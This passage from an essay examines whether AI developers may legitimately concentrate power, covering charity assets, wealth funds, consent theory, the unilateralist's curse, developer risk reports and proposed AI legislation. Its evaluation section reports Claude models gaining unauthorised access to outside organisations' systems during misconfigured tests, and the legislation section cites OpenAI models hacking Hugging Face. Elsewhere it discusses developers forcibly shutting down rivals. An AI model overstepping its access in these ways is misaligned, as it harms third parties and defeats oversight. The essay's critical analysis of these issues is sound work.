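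The Foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This is roughly $20 for each person on Earth. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or half a cent per person. Its giving has since increased. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, states that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months.

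OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but this doesn't entitle a girl in Azerbaijan to anything in particular. The OpenAI Foundation decides whom to fund, and she cannot vote for its directors or demand a grant. Property law protects the Foundation's shares, and state attorneys general can take action if a charity abandons its purpose.

The OpenAI Foundation's independence is also in doubt. When OpenAI adopted the structure, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and only one of those was due to leave the company's board within a year. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of critics, asks whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Foundation would also grow richer if OpenAI absorbed its rivals, so it is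 a poor judge of whether OpenAI should absorb them.

If the courts could no longer control the company, the Foundation could still vote to replace the directors. But the vote would have an effect only if the company's staff and AI systems obeyed the new directors.

### Shares for anyone who can buy them

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests letting people worldwide invest in the companies that build AGI. A government would set rules for responsible development, the companies would strengthen their corporate governance, and investors would have protection against expropriation. Countries could add international agreements where feasible. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that both individuals and foreign governments could invest, and that the model could involve one company or several, most likely in the United States.

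Bostrom describes the status quo as an imperfect version of this model, which he says he proposes without great conviction. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought the world a little closer to the model.

The proposal relies on property rights, which courts already know how to enforce, and shares can give outsiders votes as well as money. But investors receive both in proportion to what they invest. A rich country's investment fund could buy a large stake, while the girl's family might not be able to afford one share. This limits permutation, since people who are rich today would probably stay rich, but it does little for those who bear the risk without investing. The girl should not have to buy any compensation a developer owes her.

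Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government to respect their ownership, and it would be most tempted to seize the shares when they were most valuable. If the company grew too strong for any government to control, it could ignore its shareholders.

### Public wealth funds

A government can require companies to share. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take 50% of the largest American AI companies' stock through a one-time tax. The stock would go into a fund expected to be worth $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An independent seven-member commission would hold the voting shares, and the fund would pay yearly dividends to every American, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026).

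If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive roughly $1,000. The same money divided among everyone on Earth would come to about $44 each. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so its wealth must benefit humanity. This reason for sharing is separate from the risk people bear, but it applies just as much to Azerbaijanis, who would get nothing from the fund.

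OpenAI has reportedly discussed a smaller version of the idea, giving the US government 5% of the company. Abdullahi (2026) describes the proposal in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* and notes that it raises questions about conflicts with the government's role as regulator. A government that owned part of the leading company would profit from closing its competitors.

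Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the oil industries that pay for wealth funds in Norway and Alaska. Oil stays in the ground until someone extracts it, but much of an AI company's value lies in expected profits and in engineers who can leave, so the shares might be worth considerably less once the government had taken half of them.

A law requiring dividends is more secure than a company's promise to pay them, but a later legislature can repeal it. It also stops working if a company overpowers the state. Even if the state stays in control, a government whose machines did the work and the policing would no longer need its citizens' taxes or cooperation, and could stop the dividends with little fear of the consequences.

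### Small payments now or large promises later

Outsiders would be safest if they received their share of the profits before any developer became too powerful to sue, but the large profits would not exist yet. At the end of 2025, even the largest charity in America could have given each person on Earth only about $20. If people wait for a larger payment, they may be unable to enforce the promise to pay it.

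One possible solution is for the developer to train its AI to refuse to help break commitments to outsiders. Inspectors who verified that the AI obeys the law, as Cotra proposes, could also check for this. The solution would work only if the training was reliable and the developer could not secretly retrain the AI later.

Abundance also helps, because an actor that controlled $6 quadrillion a year could give away 5% and barely notice, so even weak goodwill might keep the payments going. This is a reason for some optimism but far from a guarantee, and the risk that a promise to pay will be broken has to count against any plan that depends on it.

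### Can money make up for lost influence?

Even if everyone reliably received $40,000 a year, they might still have lost some security. The money could replace lost income and protect them from hunger and untreated illness, but not from whoever was paying them. Larger payments would make them more dependent on the payer's goodwill. To be secure, people also need rights and someone strong enough to enforce them.

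Whether money can replace a say in the future is more controversial. The argument that it can starts from the fact that most people have little say now. A villager in Azerbaijan can't vote in the countries where the leading developers work, and has practically no influence over what they build. If she could trade what little influence she has for a comfortable income and secure control of her own life, she would probably be wise to accept.

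Bostrom and colleagues add that some reasons for political participation might disappear. Participation brings information into decisions and helps ensure that people's interests count, but a superintelligence might know more than all the voters together and predict their preferences without asking them. People might still value taking part for its own sake, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest this could come to look "quaint and perverse" if it only made decisions worse. They raise this only as a possibility.

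The first argument against this is that people's influence protects everything else they have. Somebody has to check that the AI is serving people's interests and be able to do something if it isn't, and people who have given up all their power can't do either.

Considering one person at a time is also misleading. A single vote almost never changes an election, so each voter might sensibly sell theirs for a modest sum. But if all of them sold, they would lose the ability to remove a bad government. Similarly, a power-concentrating action could take away the influence of billions of people at once, and their combined influence is worth a great deal even if the villager's share is worth very little.

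Finally, money can satisfy only some of people's wishes. Bostrom and colleagues limit epsilon-magnanimity to aims that meet little opposition except over their cost, such as basic welfare. But if half of humanity wants to create billions of digital minds and the other half wants none to exist, no payment can give both sides the world they want. Pettit and Lazar would add that dependence and inequality can wrong even people who get everything they want.

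The case for replacing influence with money is therefore strongest for private life, where people mostly want to make their own choices, and weakest for decisions that everyone has to share. Public ownership could give people some influence over those shared decisions, and Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". But under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners would vote on behalf of Americans alone. Open global investment would give votes to foreigners who could pay for them, and the Windfall Clause would give nobody a vote. The girl in Azerbaijan might get some money from one of these schemes, but she would still have no vote.

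## Who has to agree, and can an actor trust its own judgement instead?

The girl in Azerbaijan would have much less to complain about if she had agreed to the action beforehand. Consent can make an otherwise seriously wrong act permissible, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut her open. But people use "consent" to mean several different things, some much easier to obtain than others.

### Who has said yes?

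A person gives actual consent when they understand what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. Nobody could collect this from eight billion people, and requiring it would give everyone a veto, including the owner of the most reckless laboratory.

The sale of a company involves actual consent, but only from a few people. Suppose a laboratory with 200 shareholders, 2,000 employees and 100 million users sells itself to the market leader. The directors negotiate a price and the shareholders vote. A majority of the shares is usually enough to approve the sale, so owners who vote against it may have to sell anyway. The employees and users have no vote, and neither does anyone else who will be exposed to the buyer's AI or its power. The buyer can truthfully call the deal voluntary, but only in the sense that the sellers agreed to it.

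A stock market listing adds owners but does not give a company's users a say in its decisions. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest listing ever. If Anthropic later bought a rival, its new shareholders might have some say in the purchase, but its users still would not.

Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their conduct. The English philosopher John Locke thought that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied that this is like telling a man who was carried onto a ship in his sleep that he accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's reply would also apply to a developer that treated people's continued use of its products as approval of its takeovers,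 especially if it had bought all the alternatives. Even people who have never used AI would have no practical way to escape its risks.

Representative consent comes from someone people have authorised to agree for them, such as an elected legislature. No other kind of real agreement could cover millions of people, although a legislature cannot agree for foreigners, and governments raise other problems. A company cannot get the public's consent from its directors, who represent its shareholders, or from an advisory panel it chose itself, which represents nobody, however wise its members are.

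Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked, and coherent extrapolated volition depends on an elaborate version of it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. He imagined two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is missing a card. The player with the worse cards wants to abandon the hand, and points out that both would have agreed to this if asked before the game. Dworkin thought this could not bind the other player, who had never agreed. Abandoning the hand might still be fair, but the imagined agreement adds nothing to the case for it.

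Hypothetical consent has a proper use when someone cannot answer. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim because there is no time to wait and nearly everyone in that position would want to live. Once the patient wakes up, the surgeon has to ask. Most people affected by an AI takeover can answer, and their governments can be reached, so hypothetical consent is not a proper substitute for asking them.

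### Benefits nobody asked for

Some philosophers think people can owe something to the members of a scheme they never joined. H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, proposed what is now called the principle of fairness in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). Under this principle, when people run a joint scheme with rules that limit their freedom, those who have followed the rules have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. If villagers stop watering their gardens to save the reservoir during a drought, a villager who secretly waters his roses is taking advantage of his neighbours' restraint, and he owes them the same restraint even if he never promised it.

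The principle gives a good argument against a developer that refuses to join a slowdown. If four laboratories pause until safety research catches up, the fifth is safer too, and it gains ground on the others. Hart would say it owes them a similar pause.

A leader that stops its rivals from developing AI but carries on itself has little basis for claiming that they owe it restraint, because it has accepted no limits of its own. The rivals have given something up, so if anyone owes restraint in return, the leader owes it to them.

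The protected public is in a different position from the fifth laboratory. Nozick objected to Hart with the example of a public-address system, arguing that you can enjoy the music your neighbours play on it without owing them a day's work. He added that nobody may hand you a book and then take your money for it, even if you have nothing better to spend the money on. By his reasoning, a company that saved everyone from a catastrophe without asking them first could hope for gratitude but could not demand payment or obedience.

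The political theorist George Klosko argues that people can owe a share of the cost of goods that any acceptable life requires, such as national defence, whether or not they asked for them. That seems right, and protection from extinction would surely qualify. But Klosko also requires the costs to be divided fairly, and a duty to help pay for an army doesn't include a duty to let it govern. People who benefit from an action may owe something towards it, but benefiting doesn't mean they agreed to it.

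### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists think an action can be acceptable without actual consent if it is justifiable to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so a thousand people's objections to mild headaches do not add up to one as strong as a single person's objection to dying. An objection is reasonable only if the alternatives would not burden someone else even more.

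Risk makes this test difficult, because one can judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by how it turns out for each person (ex post). Suppose a leader can disable a rival's data centres with software that will also accidentally cause other machines around the world to fail. These failures will kill about 800 people, and nobody can predict who. Disabling the data centres will reduce everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%.

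Ex ante, each of the world's 8 billion people accepts an extra 1 in 10 million risk of death and escapes a 1 in 100 risk, so anyone who wants to live has reason to accept. Ex post, 800 people will certainly be dead, and there is a 99% chance that nobody else will have gained, because the catastrophe would have happened anyway or would never have happened. If we compare complaints one at a time, a death that somebody is certain to suffer outweighs a 1% chance of death, no matter how many people share that chance. The strict ex post test would therefore forbid an action that saves 80 million lives on average.

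That is very hard to believe, which is a good reason to prefer the ex ante test here. But the ex ante test is awkward too, because the same action would become unjustifiable if the leader had a list of the 800 names. Each person on it would then face certain death for the sake of the others, although the same number of people would die. Defenders of the test accept this because they see a real difference between a gamble in everyone's interest and the sacrifice of particular people. But a leader who relied on the test would have an incentive not to find out whom its plan would hurt.

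In practice, many of the people who would lose from a power-concentrating action are easy to identify beforehand. They include a rival's employees, citizens of countries hostile to the winner's government, and dissidents at home. Suppose the action lowers everyone's risk of death by one percentage point but also gives the citizens of one country a 20% chance of permanent foreign rule. Even if the action benefits the average person, those citizens could reasonably reject it if a plan with shared control would provide nearly the same safety.

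Passing a contractualist test would be a considerable achievement for such a plan. It would show that nobody had good grounds to refuse the plan, but not that everyone had agreed to it. Somebody also has to judge whether the plan passes. If the leader judges its own plan, the people with the strongest complaints depend on the leader to notice those complaints.

### What the public says

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points and reports that majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

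Racing ahead was a lower priority for the respondents. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about half thought it highly important for the US government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. But the poll covered only American adults, and more than nine in ten of the people who would live with the result are not American.

The 64% figure comes from a question about pace. Nobody asked those 2,140 people whether one developer should enforce a slower pace, by what means, or what it should gain by doing so, so the result does not give a company permission to slow everyone down. Similarly, most people want less burglary, but that does not authorise the largest security firm in town to search houses. The respondents' complaint also applies to the leading company, so if it halted its rivals and kept going at full speed, it would be doing at most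 part of what they wanted.

In the same poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Yet Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with AI, a larger share than trusted either one. People can want the government to act while doubting that it will act well, and that doubt doesn't mean they endorse anyone else.

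In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and much of the public apparently agreed on that point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that he should not be the one to set the pace. Karpf says that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

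### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes it would be absurd to wait for agreement. In December 1849, as fire spread through San Francisco, John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, ordered men to blow up a house to stop the flames. The owner, Surocco, sued because he could have rescued more of his belongings if Geary had waited. In 1853 the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Surocco v. Geary* that necessity had justified the demolition and that Geary owed him nothing.

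An equally clear case is conceivable for AI. A developer might learn that a rival will switch on a system tomorrow that will very probably kill everyone. The rival won't listen and the developer can't reach any official, but it can cut off the rival's electricity for a week. It should surely do so, because everybody's prospects would improve enormously and almost anyone would approve if asked.

This argument justifies a week without electricity, but not taking over the rival's business or staying in control after officials have been reached. Geary held public office, and even he did not get to keep the land. A fire can sometimes be put out for good, but someone could try to build dangerous AI again next year. A developer that wanted to prevent every future attempt would need permanent power, and could not plausibly claim that it never had time to ask for it.

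Even a sudden emergency can be foreseen, which is why cities give fire brigades their powers before a fire starts. AI developers have warned of catastrophe for years, and the longer they do so, the weaker the excuse that there is no time to get agreement. They could have used those years to seek authority for emergency action, with agreed limits and a duty to answer for it afterwards.

Most importantly, everyone in San Francisco could see the fire, whereas a developer who believes an AI disaster is a day away may be alone in that belief.

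### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, explain why a developer should worry if it is the only one in favour of acting. They consider several agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can carry out an initiative that would affect them all. If each acts on its own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because it takes only one agent to start it, and the agent most likely to do so is the one who most overestimates its value. An agent who is alone in favouring the initiative is therefore more likely to be mistaken than one whose view the others share.

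*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose five actors could each carry out some harmful act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. With two actors it would be 19%, and with ten it would be about 65%.

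A real case of the unilateralist's curse occurred in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments that suggested a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Most were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results, which helped draw German scientists' attention to the possibility of a bomb. Schubert (2022), in an EA Forum entry, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as another example.

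Everyone in the model has good motives, so good motives don't prevent the problem it describes. This weakens the case of a developer whose main argument for acting alone is that it means well.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas propose a "principle of conformity", which tells well-meaning agents in this position to become less willing to act alone. They can do so in three ways:

- They can talk first. If they share their evidence and reasoning, the most optimistic agent may discover its mistake.
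- If they cannot talk, each can demand stronger evidence before acting, much as a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. In the example, each actor would have to cut its chance of error from 10% to about 2% to bring the group's total back down to 10%.
- Each can defer to a rule that works well for the group, such as a majority vote, even if it remains convinced that the majority is wrong.

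The choice of rule makes an enormous difference. Suppose each of the five actors also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good act:

| Who must agree | A harmful act goes ahead | A good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| At least four | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

If everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic actor decides, and good plans can be blocked. A majority vote works well if approving a bad plan is as harmful as blocking a good one. For something irreversible, such as permanently ending all competition, it may be worth requiring four out of five actors to agree, even though this will block some good plans.

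These figures assume the actors make their mistakes independently. AI laboratories hire one another's staff and read the same research, so they will share many errors. If all five always made the same mistake, every row of the table would show 10%. A vote among laboratories is therefore less informative than it looks, and including people with different training and interests would help.

### Is the curse a reason for paralysis?

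The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without permission. It argues that a society in which nobody acted until the majority approved would have fewer whistleblowers and heretics, many of whom have been right. This is a good argument when failure is local and others can learn from it, but a much weaker one when the act could give one company permanent control of the world.

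*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse affects all agents, because an agent who understands it can allow for it. This is correct, but such an agent allows for the curse by being slower to act, which is what Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas recommend.

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might say that the curse does not apply to it, since nobody else can carry out a pivotal act. With one actor, the chance of a wrongful act is 10%, not 41%. However, several developers were racing before one won, and those most confident that they could build such systems safely had the least reason to hold back. The race may therefore have selected an overconfident leader before the question of a pivotal act came up.

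The best reply is that a laboratory building dangerous AI is also acting unilaterally, without anyone else's permission. If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a catastrophic system is safe to switch on, the chance that at least one does so is again 41%. The unilateralist's curse is therefore also a reason not to let each laboratory decide for itself.

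That is true, and it is a strong argument for some form of collective control over who builds what, but it does not favour control by the leader. Suppose the leader has four rivals, all safe, and a 10% chance of mistaking each one for dangerous. It then has a 34% chance of wrongly shutting down at least one, and the risk from its own project remains. A rival that rejected every collective procedure would have little standing to complain that the leader had not used one, but outsiders could still complain because they never rejected any.

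### How well do developers judge their own safety?

The 10% error rate is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. There is some evidence about one leading developer, Anthropic, which publishes assessments of its own risks and lets outsiders examine them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026.

In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. But METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish this, and based its own conclusion partly on evidence that had appeared since the report.

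In its next report, in August, Anthropic was less confident. A reader's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

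METR reviewed that estimate in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

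METR had much more access for its next assessments, in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a respectable reason, but the public cannot check much of what METR concluded and has to take it on trust.

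Anthropic also missed an incident when it first searched its own records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes four occasions when its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. Staff found the fourth while preparing records for METR, when they came across transcripts missing from that search. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

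METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, which counts in the company's favour, but there were problems with the evidence and methods behind that conclusion. A developer that wants to act alone needs more than a conclusion that happens to be right, because it is asking everyone else to rely on its evidence and methods.

Even METR may not be independent enough. Karpf doubts that evaluators who work in a company's offices, and could earn far more by joining it, will stay independent unless the state backs them. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

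### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' charges: Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as an advantage, in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

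More than a thousand people signed within a week. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Niko Kolodny, the critic of Pettit's theory of domination, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that the signatories disagree about almost everything, but that they all see the danger when a company comes to believe everyone is better off if it dominates.

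Amodei had answered many of these criticisms in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. Mowshowitz reprints the reply and lists Calvin's complaints, one of which was Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some matters better, but defended its strategy of a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier. As evidence that the company was sincere, he listed steps that had cost it money, including its support for California's AI safety law and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. He said the changes to its pause commitments were necessary for flexibility.

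Later in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He also proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

A petition doesn't measure risk, and few of the signatories have seen as much of Anthropic's evidence as METR has. Sacrifices are good evidence that a company is sincere, but they don't settle the main doubt, because the unilateralist's curse affects even people who are entirely sincere. Amodei's argument that good standards spread best from the company in the lead also explains why Anthropic wants to lead, and any competitor could make the same argument about itself.

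The petition does show that many informed people, including some who fear AI as much as Anthropic's founders do, would not accept the company's judgement in place of their own. They objected to a company that builds its own AI and leaves its rivals free to build theirs. A developer that wanted to shut down a rival would be asking for much more trust on much less evidence. It would have no transcripts of the rival's tests and no access to the rival's models, and it would profit from concluding that those models were dangerous.

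## Is it fairer when governments act instead of a company?

A developer that nobody trusts to judge its rivals could leave the judging to a government. Andrew Critch argued for something like this in a 2022 essay. He thinks humanity should be able to disable AI hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he objects to AI developers planning to do this themselves, because he thinks it matters who acts.

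He had heard dozens of people defend the second idea with the same argument:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to shut down the others by force.

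Critch agrees with the first step and almost all of the second, though he would say that "the world", not "the group", lets other projects continue. The third step follows only if only the leader can stop the other projects, which he thinks is false. A company on its way to AGI will probably build other startling systems first. It can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help regulate AI while there is still time.

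Critch also thinks merely intending to shut down rivals does harm. A company with such a plan has to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As the company grows, new recruits will question the plan and their colleagues will start to distrust them. If the company does build something powerful, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them. Employees who leave will tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors will fear for their physical safety as well as their business. Critch expects this fear to make them race harder and take more risks.

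He offers no data for these predictions, but they fit the 2013 race model, in which risk rises with enmity between competitors. A rival that expects the winner to destroy its hardware has much more reason to avoid losing. One critic replied that developers already have so many reasons to race that another would hardly matter.

### Will outside help come too late?

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, answered Critch with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He argued that the world had not banned it, even though everyone understands the danger of plagues and nobody stands to make a fortune from the research. Wentworth saw no reason to expect governments to do better with AI. He thought a company that planned to act alone was far more likely to succeed than one that waited for governments to act together, even allowing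 for the harms Critch describes. Yudkowsky called Critch's first idea a fairytale and told him to start by getting gain-of-function research banned.

Another participant in the discussion asked what the company would do the day after it destroyed its rivals' hardware. Governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. To prevent that, the company would need an AI that could defeat every army on Earth, and it would more or less have to become the world's government. Building an AI that could do all this safely may be about as hard as the problem the company wanted more time to solve. If so, persuading governments to act no longer looks like the harder option.

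Events since then have partly supported Critch. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work and that his prediction should lose some credit. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and that the sponsors cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face without anyone intending it. As Critch predicted, an alarming demonstration had moved outsiders to act.

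But a bill still has to become law, and time may be short. In November 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported growing fears that AI could train a more powerful successor by itself as early as summer 2027, though they thought it premature to give up on policy. Most of the strongest current bill would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028, about a year after AI might reach that point. However, the bill would let an official issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

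### Four public routes

Governments could act in several ways, which differ in who authorises the action and who can challenge it:

| Route | Who authorises it | Who can appeal | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | Usually a legislature | Developers, in court | Everyone abroad |
| One state-backed project | A government, perhaps secretly | Owners, mostly over payment | Everyone abroad, and most citizens if it is secret |
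| Allies deny chips to others | The allied governments | Exporters; the countries cut off can only negotiate | The countries cut off |
| Worldwide agreement | Every government that joins | Member states, through the treaty's institutions | States that stay out, and people whose governments do not represent them |

### Licensing by one country

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

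- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them even internally. Models would have to meet standards set by the government. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research.

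Under any of these, a public official would decide, and the leading company would face the same rules as its rivals. Both are large improvements on a shutdown by a competitor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises due process, so a developer could expect reasons and a hearing, and says emergency orders would be limited to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". People who think the regulator has approved something too dangerous would have fewer options, although the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

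The form of the limit also affects fairness between developers. Suppose the leader's AI scores 100 on some scale and a rival's scores 80. If the law lets each improve by 10% a year and both do, they will reach 110 and 88 after one year, and the leader will stay ahead for as long as the rule lasts. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 100 for everybody, the rival can catch up. A leader that lobbies for a limit on the rate of improvement is therefore offering to give up less than one that lobbies for a ceiling.

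Many people want the government to write the rules because they do not trust the companies to. A September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites social media as an example of what happens when technology companies regulate themselves.

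Companies can still shape the rules from outside government. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder than under existing law to stop the release of a dangerous model. A future developer could have far more influence if its AI was very good at persuading officials. Past some point, a government's approval would reflect little more than the company's own judgement.

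A government can also use its power almost as arbitrarily as a company. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order created a voluntary framework and ruled out mandatory licensing. It adds that in the same month the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. *The Captured Exception* complains that the government declined to make a general rule, then took a single company and "governed it by hand". *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

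By October the voluntary framework had become a de facto licensing system, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The government had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. An ethics group has sued for the details (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Developers can hardly contest the rules without being able to read them. The MONITOR Act would be fairer in this respect than the present arrangement, even if it blocked the same models, because Congress would have voted for a licensing system that everyone could see.

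A good American licensing law would give foreigners important protection from dangerous American models. But it would not give them a vote, so they could not object if the regulator was too lenient.

### One national project, or a club of allies

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A legislature could authorise such a project, which would end domestic competition if the government merged the country's AI laboratories into it. But officials would probably classify much of the work, and then the courts and the press could do little to check it. People in other countries would fare worst, because the project would exist partly to gain an advantage over some of them.

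A coalition of governments would include more people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, proposes an "entente strategy" in which democracies would secure their supply of chips, deny chips to their adversaries and build powerful AI quickly. They would then offer to share the benefits with a growing number of countries in exchange for support. Abuse would be harder because more governments would have to agree, though Cotton-Barratt's worry about legitimacy applies to coalitions too. A country outside the coalition would have to join on terms it did not write or fall behind.

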